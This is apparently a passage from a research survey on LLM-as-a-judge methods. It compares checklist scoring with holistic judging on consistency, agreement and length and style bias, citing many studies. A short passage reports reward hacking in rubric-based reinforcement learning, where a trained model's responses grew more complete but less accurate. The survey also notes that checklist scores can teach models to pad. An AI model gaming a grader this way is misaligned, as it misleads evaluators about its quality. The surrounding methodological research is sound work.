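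On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate answer into claims matched or beat holistic judging with every judge, and the difference was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Checking claims one by one may help a judge find a contradiction, which it had to do to detect these false answers.

The ASQA result depends on treating an incomplete answer as a fault. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers. One gave the date the US states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. Zhang labelled such answers fully supported. By these labels, splitting the candidate was right on 54 or 55 of the 60, holistic judging on 52 or 53, and splitting the reference on 50 to 52. This reverses the order on ASQA. The differences are tiny,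 and one person made the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. But the reversal shows that the best method can change with how complete an answer must be.

A test with 100 answers written by language models gave a similar result. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16–38% of the full answers as complete. Some of those answers probably did leave out part of the reference, so the low acceptance rate may reflect strictness rather than error.

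An instruction checklist resembles splitting the reference, since both list what a response should contain before the judge looks at the response. If the hotel reviews come without a summary, the response fails question 6. Zhang's results therefore suggest that a checklist should be good at finding omissions but too strict when it asks for more than the user needs. This is an inference from question answering, because Zhang didn't test instruction following. The comparison also suggests that a response can add false or irrelevant material without failing any question on the list.

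### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A response with ten hotel reviews could meet all eight requirements and still be useless, for example if five reviews read "Great hotel", five read "Bad hotel", and an accurate summary followed. A user who wants to fill a sample web page probably expects varied reviews that sound as if real guests wrote them, but neither the instruction nor the checklist includes this. A holistic judge can mark the response down for repetitive, unrealistic reviews, as it can for paragraphs that contradict each other or a letter unlikely to persuade its reader.

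*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that giving judges a checklist can change which model they prefer. The paper compared a model before and after training on checklist scores. Strong judges with the checklists preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

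But a holistic judge doesn't reliably notice what is missing. Without a checklist, in the security experiment by Asgari and colleagues, Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that left out one of the planted problems, and Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. The prompt had no instruction to look for omissions.

A checklist can include a general question to catch problems its writer didn't foresee. In a further test, Asgari and colleagues used 12 reports that each omitted a real weakness outside the planted scenario. The hand-written checklists caught none of these omissions. Another set of checklists, which asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system, caught all 12. When Opus later revised this second set, it removed that question from nearly every checklist, once calling it "vague", and the revised checklists caught only one to three of the 12. The question worked because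 the judge could compare the report with a full inventory of the system. A judge of hotel reviews has no such inventory, so answering a question like "Does the response meet the user's unstated needs?" would require a small holistic judgement.

The method in *Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in the checklist before any scoring begins. A language model writes a response that satisfies every item. The method then uses a second prompt to identify which specific facts, warnings or steps are still missing. For the hotel reviews, this could reveal that "Great hotel" satisfies the list. But the model may add requirements of its own, as the revisers did in the security experiment. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) prevents such additions by tying every item to an exact quotation from the task, but this also excludes sensible requirements that the user left unsaid.

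### Combining the two scores

If checklists and holistic judges miss different faults, a combination might do better than either. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested DualJudge, which combines a direct overall score with a score built from several weighted criteria. As in ICW, the weights come from comparing the criteria in pairs, but the judge also rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 to 9. One version treats each rating as a range, which is narrower when the judge is more confident.

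The final score is

$$S = \alpha S_{\text{criteria}} + (1 - \alpha) S_{\text{direct}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{-7\,\text{CR}}$$

where CR, the consistency ratio, measures how much the comparisons contradict one another. If they are perfectly consistent, CR is 0 and the direct score has no influence. At a CR of 0.1, the two scores count about equally. This makes sense only up to a point, because a judge can compare criteria consistently and still misjudge the response, or have a list that omits what matters most.

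He and colleagues tested DualJudge on 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. With scores from 1 to 10, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.6% for gpt-oss-20b and from 75.8% to 82.1% for gpt-oss-120b. The gain was much smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, which started at 82.7%. The best judge, Qwen3.5-35B, was 87.4% accurate with the direct score alone and no more accurate with the combination. With scores from 1 to 5, its accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

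These results are weak evidence for using hybrids to judge instruction following. JudgeBench mostly tests whether a judge can recognize the correct answer to a problem in maths, coding, reasoning or an academic subject, and DualJudge used the same criteria for every question in a category rather than requirements taken from an instruction. Averaging could also hide the disagreements that matter most. If the restaurant reviews score 7/8 on the checklist and 1/5 from a holistic judge, an evaluator who sees both scores would know to read the response, but a middling combined score would hide the problem.

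## Which method gives more consistent scores?

An AI judge may change its verdict when it assesses the same response again or when the prompt is reworded, and another judge model may disagree with it. The best evidence for decomposed scoring is about agreement between judge models. Most studies of repeated runs and rewording didn't apply both methods to the same responses, so they can't show which is more consistent.

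### The same judge on repeated runs

Some judges often give different judgements when they repeat the same evaluation. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MTBench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.56 for Qwen 3 and 0.27 for Llama 3.1. On news summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were much more consistent when rating coherence than fluency, so consistency depends on the criterion as well as the judge.

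Consistency also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts five times. Agreement between the runs, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.89 at a temperature near zero but 0.39 at 0.7.

Verdicts on single criteria change between runs too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch sent the same all-at-once requests to three judges twice, and 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed. If each of the eight hotel-review verdicts independently had a 10% chance of changing, at least one would change 57% of the time. The share of requirements met would usually move by only one or two eighths, but under all-pass scoring, a single change could turn a pass into a fail.

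### Agreement between judge models

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, tested whether judge models agree more when yes/no questions replace ratings. They built each checklist in three steps:

1. People chose a broad quality, such as fluency, and divided it into parts, such as grammar and readability. They wrote a few yes/no questions for these parts, for example "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
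2. GPT-4o added questions about related points, such as whether every sentence is complete, and more specific ones, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly.
3. GPT-4o removed questions that overlapped, didn't fit the quality, or for which YES didn't mean a better text.

The finished lists had 20 to 35 questions for each quality. The score is the share of YES answers. The judges answered several questions per call, because a pilot showed no noticeable difference from answering one at a time.

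Lee and colleagues used 12 judge models and compared CheckEval with G-Eval, a widely used prompt that asks for a numerical rating of each quality. The main datasets were SummEval, which has 1,600 news summaries, and Topical-Chat, which has replies in conversations about supplied facts. These are the Fleiss's kappas between judges. For the "yes/no" columns, Lee and colleagues turned G-Eval's ratings into two categories, high and low. They tried two cut-offs, and the table gives the better result:

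| Judges | SummEval: G-Eval | G-Eval as yes/no | CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | G-Eval as yes/no | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Large, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small, Gemma-2-27B, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
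| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The checklists clearly made scores more consistent on SummEval, even with G-Eval's scores converted to yes/no. On Topical-Chat, most of the gain came from the medium and large open models. A third dataset, QAGS, is used to judge whether summaries are factually consistent. G-Eval's scores there were already yes/no, and CheckEval raised the kappa between all 12 judges by only about 0.05.

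The paper's main result is an average gain of 0.45 in agreement. This matches the average gain over G-Eval in Krippendorff's alpha across all the groups of judges and the two main datasets. The same average in kappa is 0.23 (0.36 on SummEval and 0.10 on Topical-Chat). The kappa figure is probably safer to rely on. The two measures should be almost equal on yes/no data. However, for G-Eval's yes/no verdicts on whether Topical-Chat replies were grounded in the supplied facts, the three large judges have an alpha of 0.003 and a kappa of 0.73.

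Lee and colleagues also report a fall in score variance, but this refers to how much the judges differed in their correlation with human ratings. On SummEval, the 12 judges' average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.40 with G-Eval and 0.48 with CheckEval, and the standard deviation across judges fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Judges that had correlated poorly with human ratings under G-Eval improved most. Mistral-Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45 and GPT-4o's from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On Topical-Chat, however, Mistral-Small's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

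These tasks mainly test the quality of a text, not compliance with detailed instructions, and the same questions apply to every summary. Pan and colleagues' work is closer to instruction following. They found that separate calls and explanations narrowed the gap between judges, but they had no overall rating for comparison.

Judges that score several qualities separately can still disagree about how strict to be. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges each mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times, scoring five competencies. Their average totals, out of 1,000, ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

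Differences between judges accounted for 32% of the variation in these totals, and repeated runs for 8%. Changing the judge model is therefore riskier than rerunning the same one, even when the new model is an update. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. When judges gave one overall score instead of five, some became stricter and others more lenient, so an evaluator can't switch methods halfway through a comparison.

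### When the prompt changes

Subasic and colleagues gave five judge models five wordings of each prompt. In one wording, the question was "Is the response understandable?", and in another, it was whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". People considered the wordings largely equivalent, but the average kappa between the models' scores under different wordings was only about 0.40. Human annotators who worked from the same set of wordings reached 0.80.

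After correction for chance, the judges agreed less on yes/no questions than on ratings, although they gave identical verdicts more often on the yes/no questions (32% against 14%). The average kappa was 0.31 for the yes/no question about understandability and 0.69 for a five-point rating of whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. The researchers tested 25 judges on 880 items with two wordings each, and also repeated each wording unchanged. If a judge gave the same verdict on 95% of items after a repeat and 85% after a rewording, they counted a 10-point drop in consistency. The drop was largest for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times that of the next task. The other tasks were a yes/no judgment of whether a statement was factually correct and two kinds of pairwise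 choice. Coherence ratings were still the least stable when the researchers reduced them to two categories.

Both results make sense if a specific criterion matters more for consistency than a yes/no format. A judge has something definite to check when asked whether a statement is true or an answer follows from the evidence, while "coherent" and "understandable" leave more to interpretation. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier research in which human raters were more consistent with fine scales than with coarse or binary ones. Researchers would need to reword both a rating prompt and a checklist for the same quality to separate the effect of the format from that of the criterion.

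Pairwise choices are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared responses to ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts. The response that won most often changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Taking a majority over 20 trials removes much of the run-to-run noise, so the wording probably caused most of these changes.

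Sunkavalli's results suggest that separate scores may be more consistent. After the marking guide was paraphrased, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed similar for the Portuguese essays, which had five scores (a Kendall correlation of 0.89). It changed much more for English essays with one overall score (0.56). But the language, the essays and the guides also differed, so the number of scores may not be the reason.

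### When one impression affects every score

Separate scores can agree with one another merely because of the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. A judge that rates a set of hotel reviews highly for wit might be too quick to accept that each one is a single sentence long. Its eight verdicts would then be less independent than they appear.

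To measure halo, Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. If the gaps between a judge's actual and predicted scores rise and fall together across competencies, the judge's overall impression of the essay may be the cause. A correlation of 0 between these gaps means no halo by this measure.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the main analysis, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The judges' average halo on the Portuguese essays was 0.26, compared with a human baseline of 0.15. The difference barely passed the margin of 0.10 set in advance. However, the human baseline came from English essays marked on different qualities.

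Sunkavalli then had the judges mark those English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, and analysed everyone's scores together. This reversed the result:

| English essays | Median halo of the AI judges | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the AI judges, so the measure depends heavily on which other judges are included. Sunkavalli ran the second check only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved.

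Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced halo for five of six inexpensive judges. The median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same 125 essays. This supports checking qualities one at a time when an evaluator needs to know which are weak. The test used numerical scores, though, so the benefit may be smaller for specific yes/no questions.

### Judges that agree on the wrong answer

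CheckEval's results show that model judges can agree with one another much more than they agree with people. On SummEval's relevance questions, the three large open models had a kappa of 0.88 with one another. Three people who answered the same questions about 100 of the summaries had a kappa of 0.53. The three models and three people together had a kappa of 0.49. If the models agreed as closely on those 100 summaries as on the whole dataset, the kappa between a model and a person was only about 0.35.

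Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with newer judges. They compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer but writes no text. On seven datasets, most of the criteria were ordinal, which means that raters chose from several ordered levels. The table gives average weighted kappas for these criteria when the three language models checked them one at a time:

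| What the judges assessed | Between judges | Between judges and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| English learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| An assistant's replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The judges also made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each dataset, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. When they repeated the test with a second classifier in Jev's place, 86.5% of the verdicts matched its wrong answers, compared with an expected 47.9%.

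Not all of these are clear errors, because the human raters often disagreed about the same items. The judges may also lack conventions that the raters knew. On the learners' essays, for instance, people gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, but no judge in Jev's group did so more than about 4%. Judges that share a standard this strict will agree closely with one another and still all score too low.

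Showing the judges the whole checklist at once didn't help. They repeated 243 of 251 confident errors. The judges gave a verdict on every criterion in both set-ups, so neither tests overall scores.

Reading the whole list had a mixed effect on accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons, one for each language model on each of nine datasets, and found a clear difference in four. Luna and Gemini became about 6 points more accurate on the learners' essays. Luna became 5.3 points less accurate on the long answers and Gemini 4.5 points less accurate on the assistant's replies, but these two losses are less certain after correcting for the number of comparisons.

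The choice of set-up still affects individual verdicts. On the items that Rao and Callison-Burch reran, switching between the two set-ups changed about 11% of Gemini's verdicts and 22% to 23% of the other models'. Repeating the same request changed fewer verdicts. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so model updates may have caused some of the changes.

### Many narrow calls or several overall ratings?

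In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, checking criteria one at a time took 4.9 times as many calls as checking them all at once, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. With either method, the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for each criterion, and its output, including its reasoning, makes up most of the cost.

An evaluator who can make eight calls for the hotel reviews could instead use them to get eight overall ratings and average them. This would reduce random variation but would not correct for a judge's strictness. In Sunkavalli's data, repeated runs gave totals with a typical spread of about 43 points out of 1,000. Averaging eight runs would reduce that to about 15, but the strictest judge would still be 189 points below the human scores. Using 100 human-marked essays to estimate and correct each judge's average error helped more,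 lowering the typical error across judges from 191 points to 160.

A small experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to comparing the methods with equal compute. They had Mistral-Large rate Topical-Chat replies three times with G-Eval and averaged the ratings. Averaging didn't improve the Spearman correlation with human ratings, which stayed at 0.639. CheckEval's correlation was 0.645, so there was little gap to close with this judge. The experiment also didn't equalize compute, since each G-Eval rating could use up to 20 output tokens and a CheckEval reply could use up to 200.

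None of these studies gave the two methods the same amount of compute. A fair test would do so, using it for either separate verdicts or repeated overall ratings, and compare both with human judgements of instruction following. It should also include single ratings from several different models, because averaging them can reduce the effect of one judge being unusually strict or lenient, while averaging repeated ratings from the same judge does not.

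## Does scoring requirements separately stop judges from rewarding length and style?

Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer responses higher even when they are no better. It is hard to measure because longer responses often are better. If a prompt asks for hotel reviews and a summary, a response with the summary is longer than one without it and also meets more requirements, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. To measure the bias, researchers need either a statistical correction for length or pairs in which one response is longer or more polished without being better.

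### Early evidence from judging whole responses

LLMBar, which Furuhashi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used to test judges, includes pairs in which one response reads well but doesn't do what the user asked, while a plainer response does. Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). For many of its adversarial pairs, they took an instruction, found a similar one that asked for something different, and used a strong model's response to the second instruction as the worse response to the first. In Liu and colleagues' test, open models did little better than guessing on the adversarial pairs, even after writing questions about the instruction.

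Response length could substantially change scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark from the same period. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses with those of a baseline model, and the model's score was its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 23% when it was prompted to be concise and 64% when it was prompted to be verbose.

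Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the advantage of model $m$ over baseline $b$, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is the typical size of that difference. The last term accounts for instructions that suit one model better. After fitting the formula, the method sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. If a model's only advantage is a length term of 0.6, its win rate falls from 65% to 50%.

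With this correction, the baseline's win rate changed to 42% for concise responses and 52% for verbose ones. The correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so it may also remove credit that a longer response deserves. Because it corrects a model's average, it can't be used to identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

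### What current judges do with padding

Recent measurements disagree about whether length bias persists. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench and correlated each judge's choices with the difference in length. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, which is surprisingly low. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02, and even an unbiased judge should slightly favour longer answers if they are more complete in some pairs. The judges used only one prompt, so the result may not carry over to other ways of judging.

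*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length more directly, with 50 pairs in which the longer response expanded the shorter one without adding facts. On a measure where 0 means no preference and positive scores favour the expanded response, Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. The judges also responded to quality, choosing the longer response between 88% and 100% of the time when it was more complete.

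The newest judges tend to punish padding instead. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, in which one answer was clearer and more coherent. GPT-4 Turbo had written padded and emotional versions of these answers. Each judge gave one overall verdict, with instructions to ignore length. The table shows how often it chose the better answer:

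| Judge | Original pair | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer | Emotional tone on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% | 30% |

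GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding in both better and worse answers. For the five judges from 2026, padding the worse answer hardly changed accuracy, but padding the better answer lowered it by 10 to 19 points. A benchmark that pads only the worse answer, as the original version of this test did, would not have shown this drop.

Lukassen and colleagues count these reversals as bias, though some may be sound judgements. Padding can make an answer less clear, and the two original answers differed mainly in clarity and coherence. Lukassen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the emotional versions. Even so, an angry tone on the better answer changed 80% of verdicts for the median 2026 judge, and even a cheerful tone changed 44%.

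Agreement with people doesn't rule out length bias either. In Kucia and colleagues' study of essay marking, human markers' overall scores correlated with essay length at 0.71, and the AI judge's scores depended on length much less. On another collection of essays, where markers scored traits separately, the judge's correlation with length was 0.33, slightly higher than the human markers'. The collections differ in too many ways to show whether scoring traits separately caused the difference.

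### How much style counts in an overall choice

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured which qualities predict a judge's overall choice. The study gave 21 judges about 50,000 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response and also compared the two on 87 attributes, such as warmth, verbosity and correctness. The judge compared each attribute in a separate call, once with the responses in each order, and a comparison counted only if the judge gave the same answer both times.

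They then fitted a formula for each judge:

$$P(\text{chooses A}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if the judge found more of attribute $k$ in response A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if its answers were inconsistent or it saw no difference. The weight $w_k$ measures how strongly that attribute predicts the overall choice, and $b$ allows for a general preference for A or B.

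The next table gives the average size of selected weights on a scale where the average attribute has a weight of 1. It shows the strength of the connection but not its direction, so a large weight on verbosity could mean that judges like it or dislike it. The last column shows how often two judges agreed about an attribute when they disagreed about which response was better overall:

| Attribute | Average size of weight | Agreement when overall choices differed |
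|---|---|---|
| Final answer correctness | 3.94 | 66.0% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 2.49 | 70.5% |
| Instruction adherence | 2.28 | 74.6% |
| Empathy | 1.62 | 87.5% |
| Warmth | 1.41 | 86.0% |
| Conciseness | 1.29 | 76.6% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Friendliness | 0.60 | 83.8% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 84.5% |

Correctness and following instructions mattered most among these attributes, but style still counted. Judges varied widely. Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, and formatting was the strongest positive influence on Mistral-24B. The weights for the length-related attributes (verbosity, detail and elaboration) are hard to interpret separately because these attributes usually rise together and the formula divides the credit among them.

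Judges usually agreed about which response was more verbose, even when they preferred different responses. They agreed much less about which one followed the instruction. This suggests that asking about instruction following separately isn't enough if the question remains broad. A judge asked "Which response follows the instruction better?" still has to find the requirements and weigh them, which isn't necessary with a specific question like "Does the summary consist of two sentences?"

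These agreement rates also depend on excluding inconsistent answers. For constraint satisfaction, both judges gave a consistent answer in only 2.9% of the cases where they disagreed overall. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each attribute for the 19 more reliable judges, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.7% for overall choices.

Separate judgements let an evaluator decide how much length should count, and the right weight depends on the purpose. Choosing the more verbose response matched the reference labels 79% of the time on Nectar, a collection with AI-written preferences, but only 27% on the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. When Cao and colleagues used each collection's labels to learn new weights for it, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

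They also compared these learned weights with a prompt that listed the same six attributes and left the judge to combine them. The learned weights did better for three of four judges. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy was 70.9% with learned weights and 68.1% with the prompt. Part of that advantage comes from fitting the weights to labelled examples, so it can't all be due to judging the attributes separately.

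### Why narrow questions might help, and why they might not

A narrow question leaves the judge little room to reward style. Whether a summary has two sentences doesn't depend on how charming it is. If the instruction sets a length limit, the judge can count extra length as a fault. A response fails question 3 if it adds a sentence to one hotel review, and question 7 if it adds one to the summary.

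Most checklist questions don't limit length, though. Adding a page of unnecessary introduction to the hotel guest questionnaire would leave all three checklist answers at YES, so it would still score 3/3. A holistic judge from 2026 might well mark it down.

If every question asks whether the response includes something, adding text can raise the score a response deserves but never lower it. A response that mentions twenty possible causes of a problem is more likely to include the three on the checklist than one that mentions the four most likely causes. This is helpful when completeness is the goal, but it also rewards guessing. The incentive matters more when developers train a model on the score, because the model can learn to write longer responses.

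Style can also influence a judge's answers to vague questions. A judge could answer YES to "Would it help hotel guests write reviews?" partly because the questionnaire looks professional or has a warm tone. Through the halo effect, a good overall impression can also make a judge more likely to answer YES to narrower questions.

An evaluator can add a question that penalizes padding. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of scoring, allow criteria with negative weights for this purpose. When a checklist has both positive and negative weights, the score is

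$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $v_i$ is 1 if the response meets it. If the three questionnaire questions each have a weight of 1 and "contains unnecessary material" has a weight of −1, the padded version scores 2/3 instead of 3/3. But the penalty works only if the judge recognizes the padding.

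### Can a judge recognize a response that is too long?

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that a language model wrote. Each conversation has labels for six criteria, and one of them is whether the response is too brief, too verbose or just right. Gemini-3-Flash judged each criterion in a separate call:

| Label in the dataset | Judged too brief | Judged too verbose | Judged just right |
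|---|---|---|---|
| Too brief (20) | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Too verbose (14) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Just right (66) | 1 | 0 | 65 |

The judge caught 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too verbose. Its overall accuracy on this criterion was still 81% because most responses had a suitable length. If a judge caught padding this rarely, the negative weight in the questionnaire example would lower the average score of padded responses by only about 0.05.

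This result shows how well the judge recognizes excess length when asked about it. It doesn't show that longer responses got higher total scores. The labels are also uncertain. When an annotator relabelled half the conversations, agreement on response length had a kappa of only 0.51, the lowest of the six criteria. The result comes from one judge and 14 verbose responses, so the rate could easily differ with other judges or responses.

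Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a separate question will catch padding. It also seems to conflict with how 2026 judges penalized padding when comparing pairs of responses. One possible reason is that judges may find it easier to see that a 400-word answer adds nothing to a 200-word one than to decide whether 400 words are too many without another answer for comparison. But the two studies used different judges and texts, so this is a guess.

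Even when a judge recognizes excess length, points gained on other criteria can outweigh the penalty. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had the small model Llama 3.1 8B write reviews of ten research papers and scored them on ten criteria. Gemini-3-Flash then used the failed criteria to rewrite the model's instructions. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but the share of reviews that counted as concise fell from 100% to 50%. With instructions written by an expert, the average score was 0.82 and every review was concise. Gemini's instructions asked for a more detailed structure, which gained more points on other criteria than the reviews lost on concision.

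### Length and marks in exam answers

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no preference for length when AI judges marked exam answers against an official scoring guide. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered them, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The same six configurations then marked every answer three times.

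A judge saw the question, the official answer if there was one, and the marking criteria. It chose a level for each criterion, and the levels added up to the mark. As a check, Lin included a blank answer sheet, which always got zero, and a sheet of official answers, which got 99% on average. The judges gave 3,456 marks in all.

Among answers to the same question, longer ones usually scored higher. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74. On their own, these correlations would suggest strong length bias, but Sonnet and Luna had almost equal average scores (87.5% and 86.8%) even though Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long (roughly 520 characters compared with 230).

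A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a question is worth four marks, one for each point the answer covers. A concise writer needs 50 characters for each point, and a wordy writer needs 115. Each writes three answers:

| Points covered | Concise writer | Wordy writer | Mark for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 characters | 230 characters | 2 |
| 3 | 150 characters | 345 characters | 3 |
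| 4 | 200 characters | 460 characters | 4 |

The judge here awards marks only for the points an answer covers and ignores length. Length and mark still have a rank correlation of +0.48 across the six answers, because each writer needs more characters to cover more points. The wordy writer's answers are 2.3 times as long as the other writer's, but both writers average 3 marks, so the wordy style doesn't raise the mark.

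Lin's correlations are higher than the one in this example, perhaps because the two models' answers overlapped in length on some questions. The longer answers could also have done slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few, which would leave the averages equal but look less reassuring.

A larger problem is that the two models may have written answers of different quality. If Luna's answers were more accurate but the judges gave Sonnet's answers extra credit for length, the two effects could cancel out and leave the averages the same. No human graders marked the answers, so the study can't rule this out. Luna's score rose from 79.0% at low effort to 93.4% at high effort while its answers stayed about the same length, so the judges rewarded something besides length, but they may also have rewarded length.

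### The official answer mattered more than the criteria

The judges agreed closely. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between judges for only 0.2%. Having the judge reason more changed the average mark by at most 0.6 percentage points, and stronger judges gave nearly the same marks as cheaper ones. Neither model showed any sign of favouring its own answers.

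Lin removed parts of the scoring guide for 12 of the questions to find out which part produced this agreement. The judges then marked the same answers again. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in marks that reflects differences between answers. A value of 1 would mean the judges were interchangeable.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | Reliability | Change in average mark |
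|---|---|---|
| Official answer and marking criteria | 0.880 | None |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well sharply reduced reliability and made the judges more generous. They could still tell good answers from bad ones on a maths question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the gaps between the models' marks shrank by about two-thirds.

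This fits the earlier evidence that a reference answer can help a judge at least as much as a list of questions. But it is weak evidence against checklists, because only six of the 12 questions had more than one criterion, and three had no official answer to remove. An exam question with one correct answer also differs from a request for ten hotel reviews, which has many good responses and no single text to compare them with.

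The experiment provides even less evidence about length bias, because Lin analysed length only with the full scoring guide. The marks from all three conditions are public, so another researcher could check whether a preference for longer answers appears when the guide is removed, which would suggest that the guide prevents it.

The effect of style was hardest to test in essays, where style probably matters most. The six sets of essays scored within about 4 percentage points of each other at every level of guidance. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and only human markers could determine which.

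### Judging the same padded answer with one question or six

The most direct test would pad or restyle a response and have the same AI judge score both versions with each method. No published experiment seems to have done this with language models that write out their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues come closest, but they used Jev and seven similar classifiers, which give probabilities instead of written verdicts.

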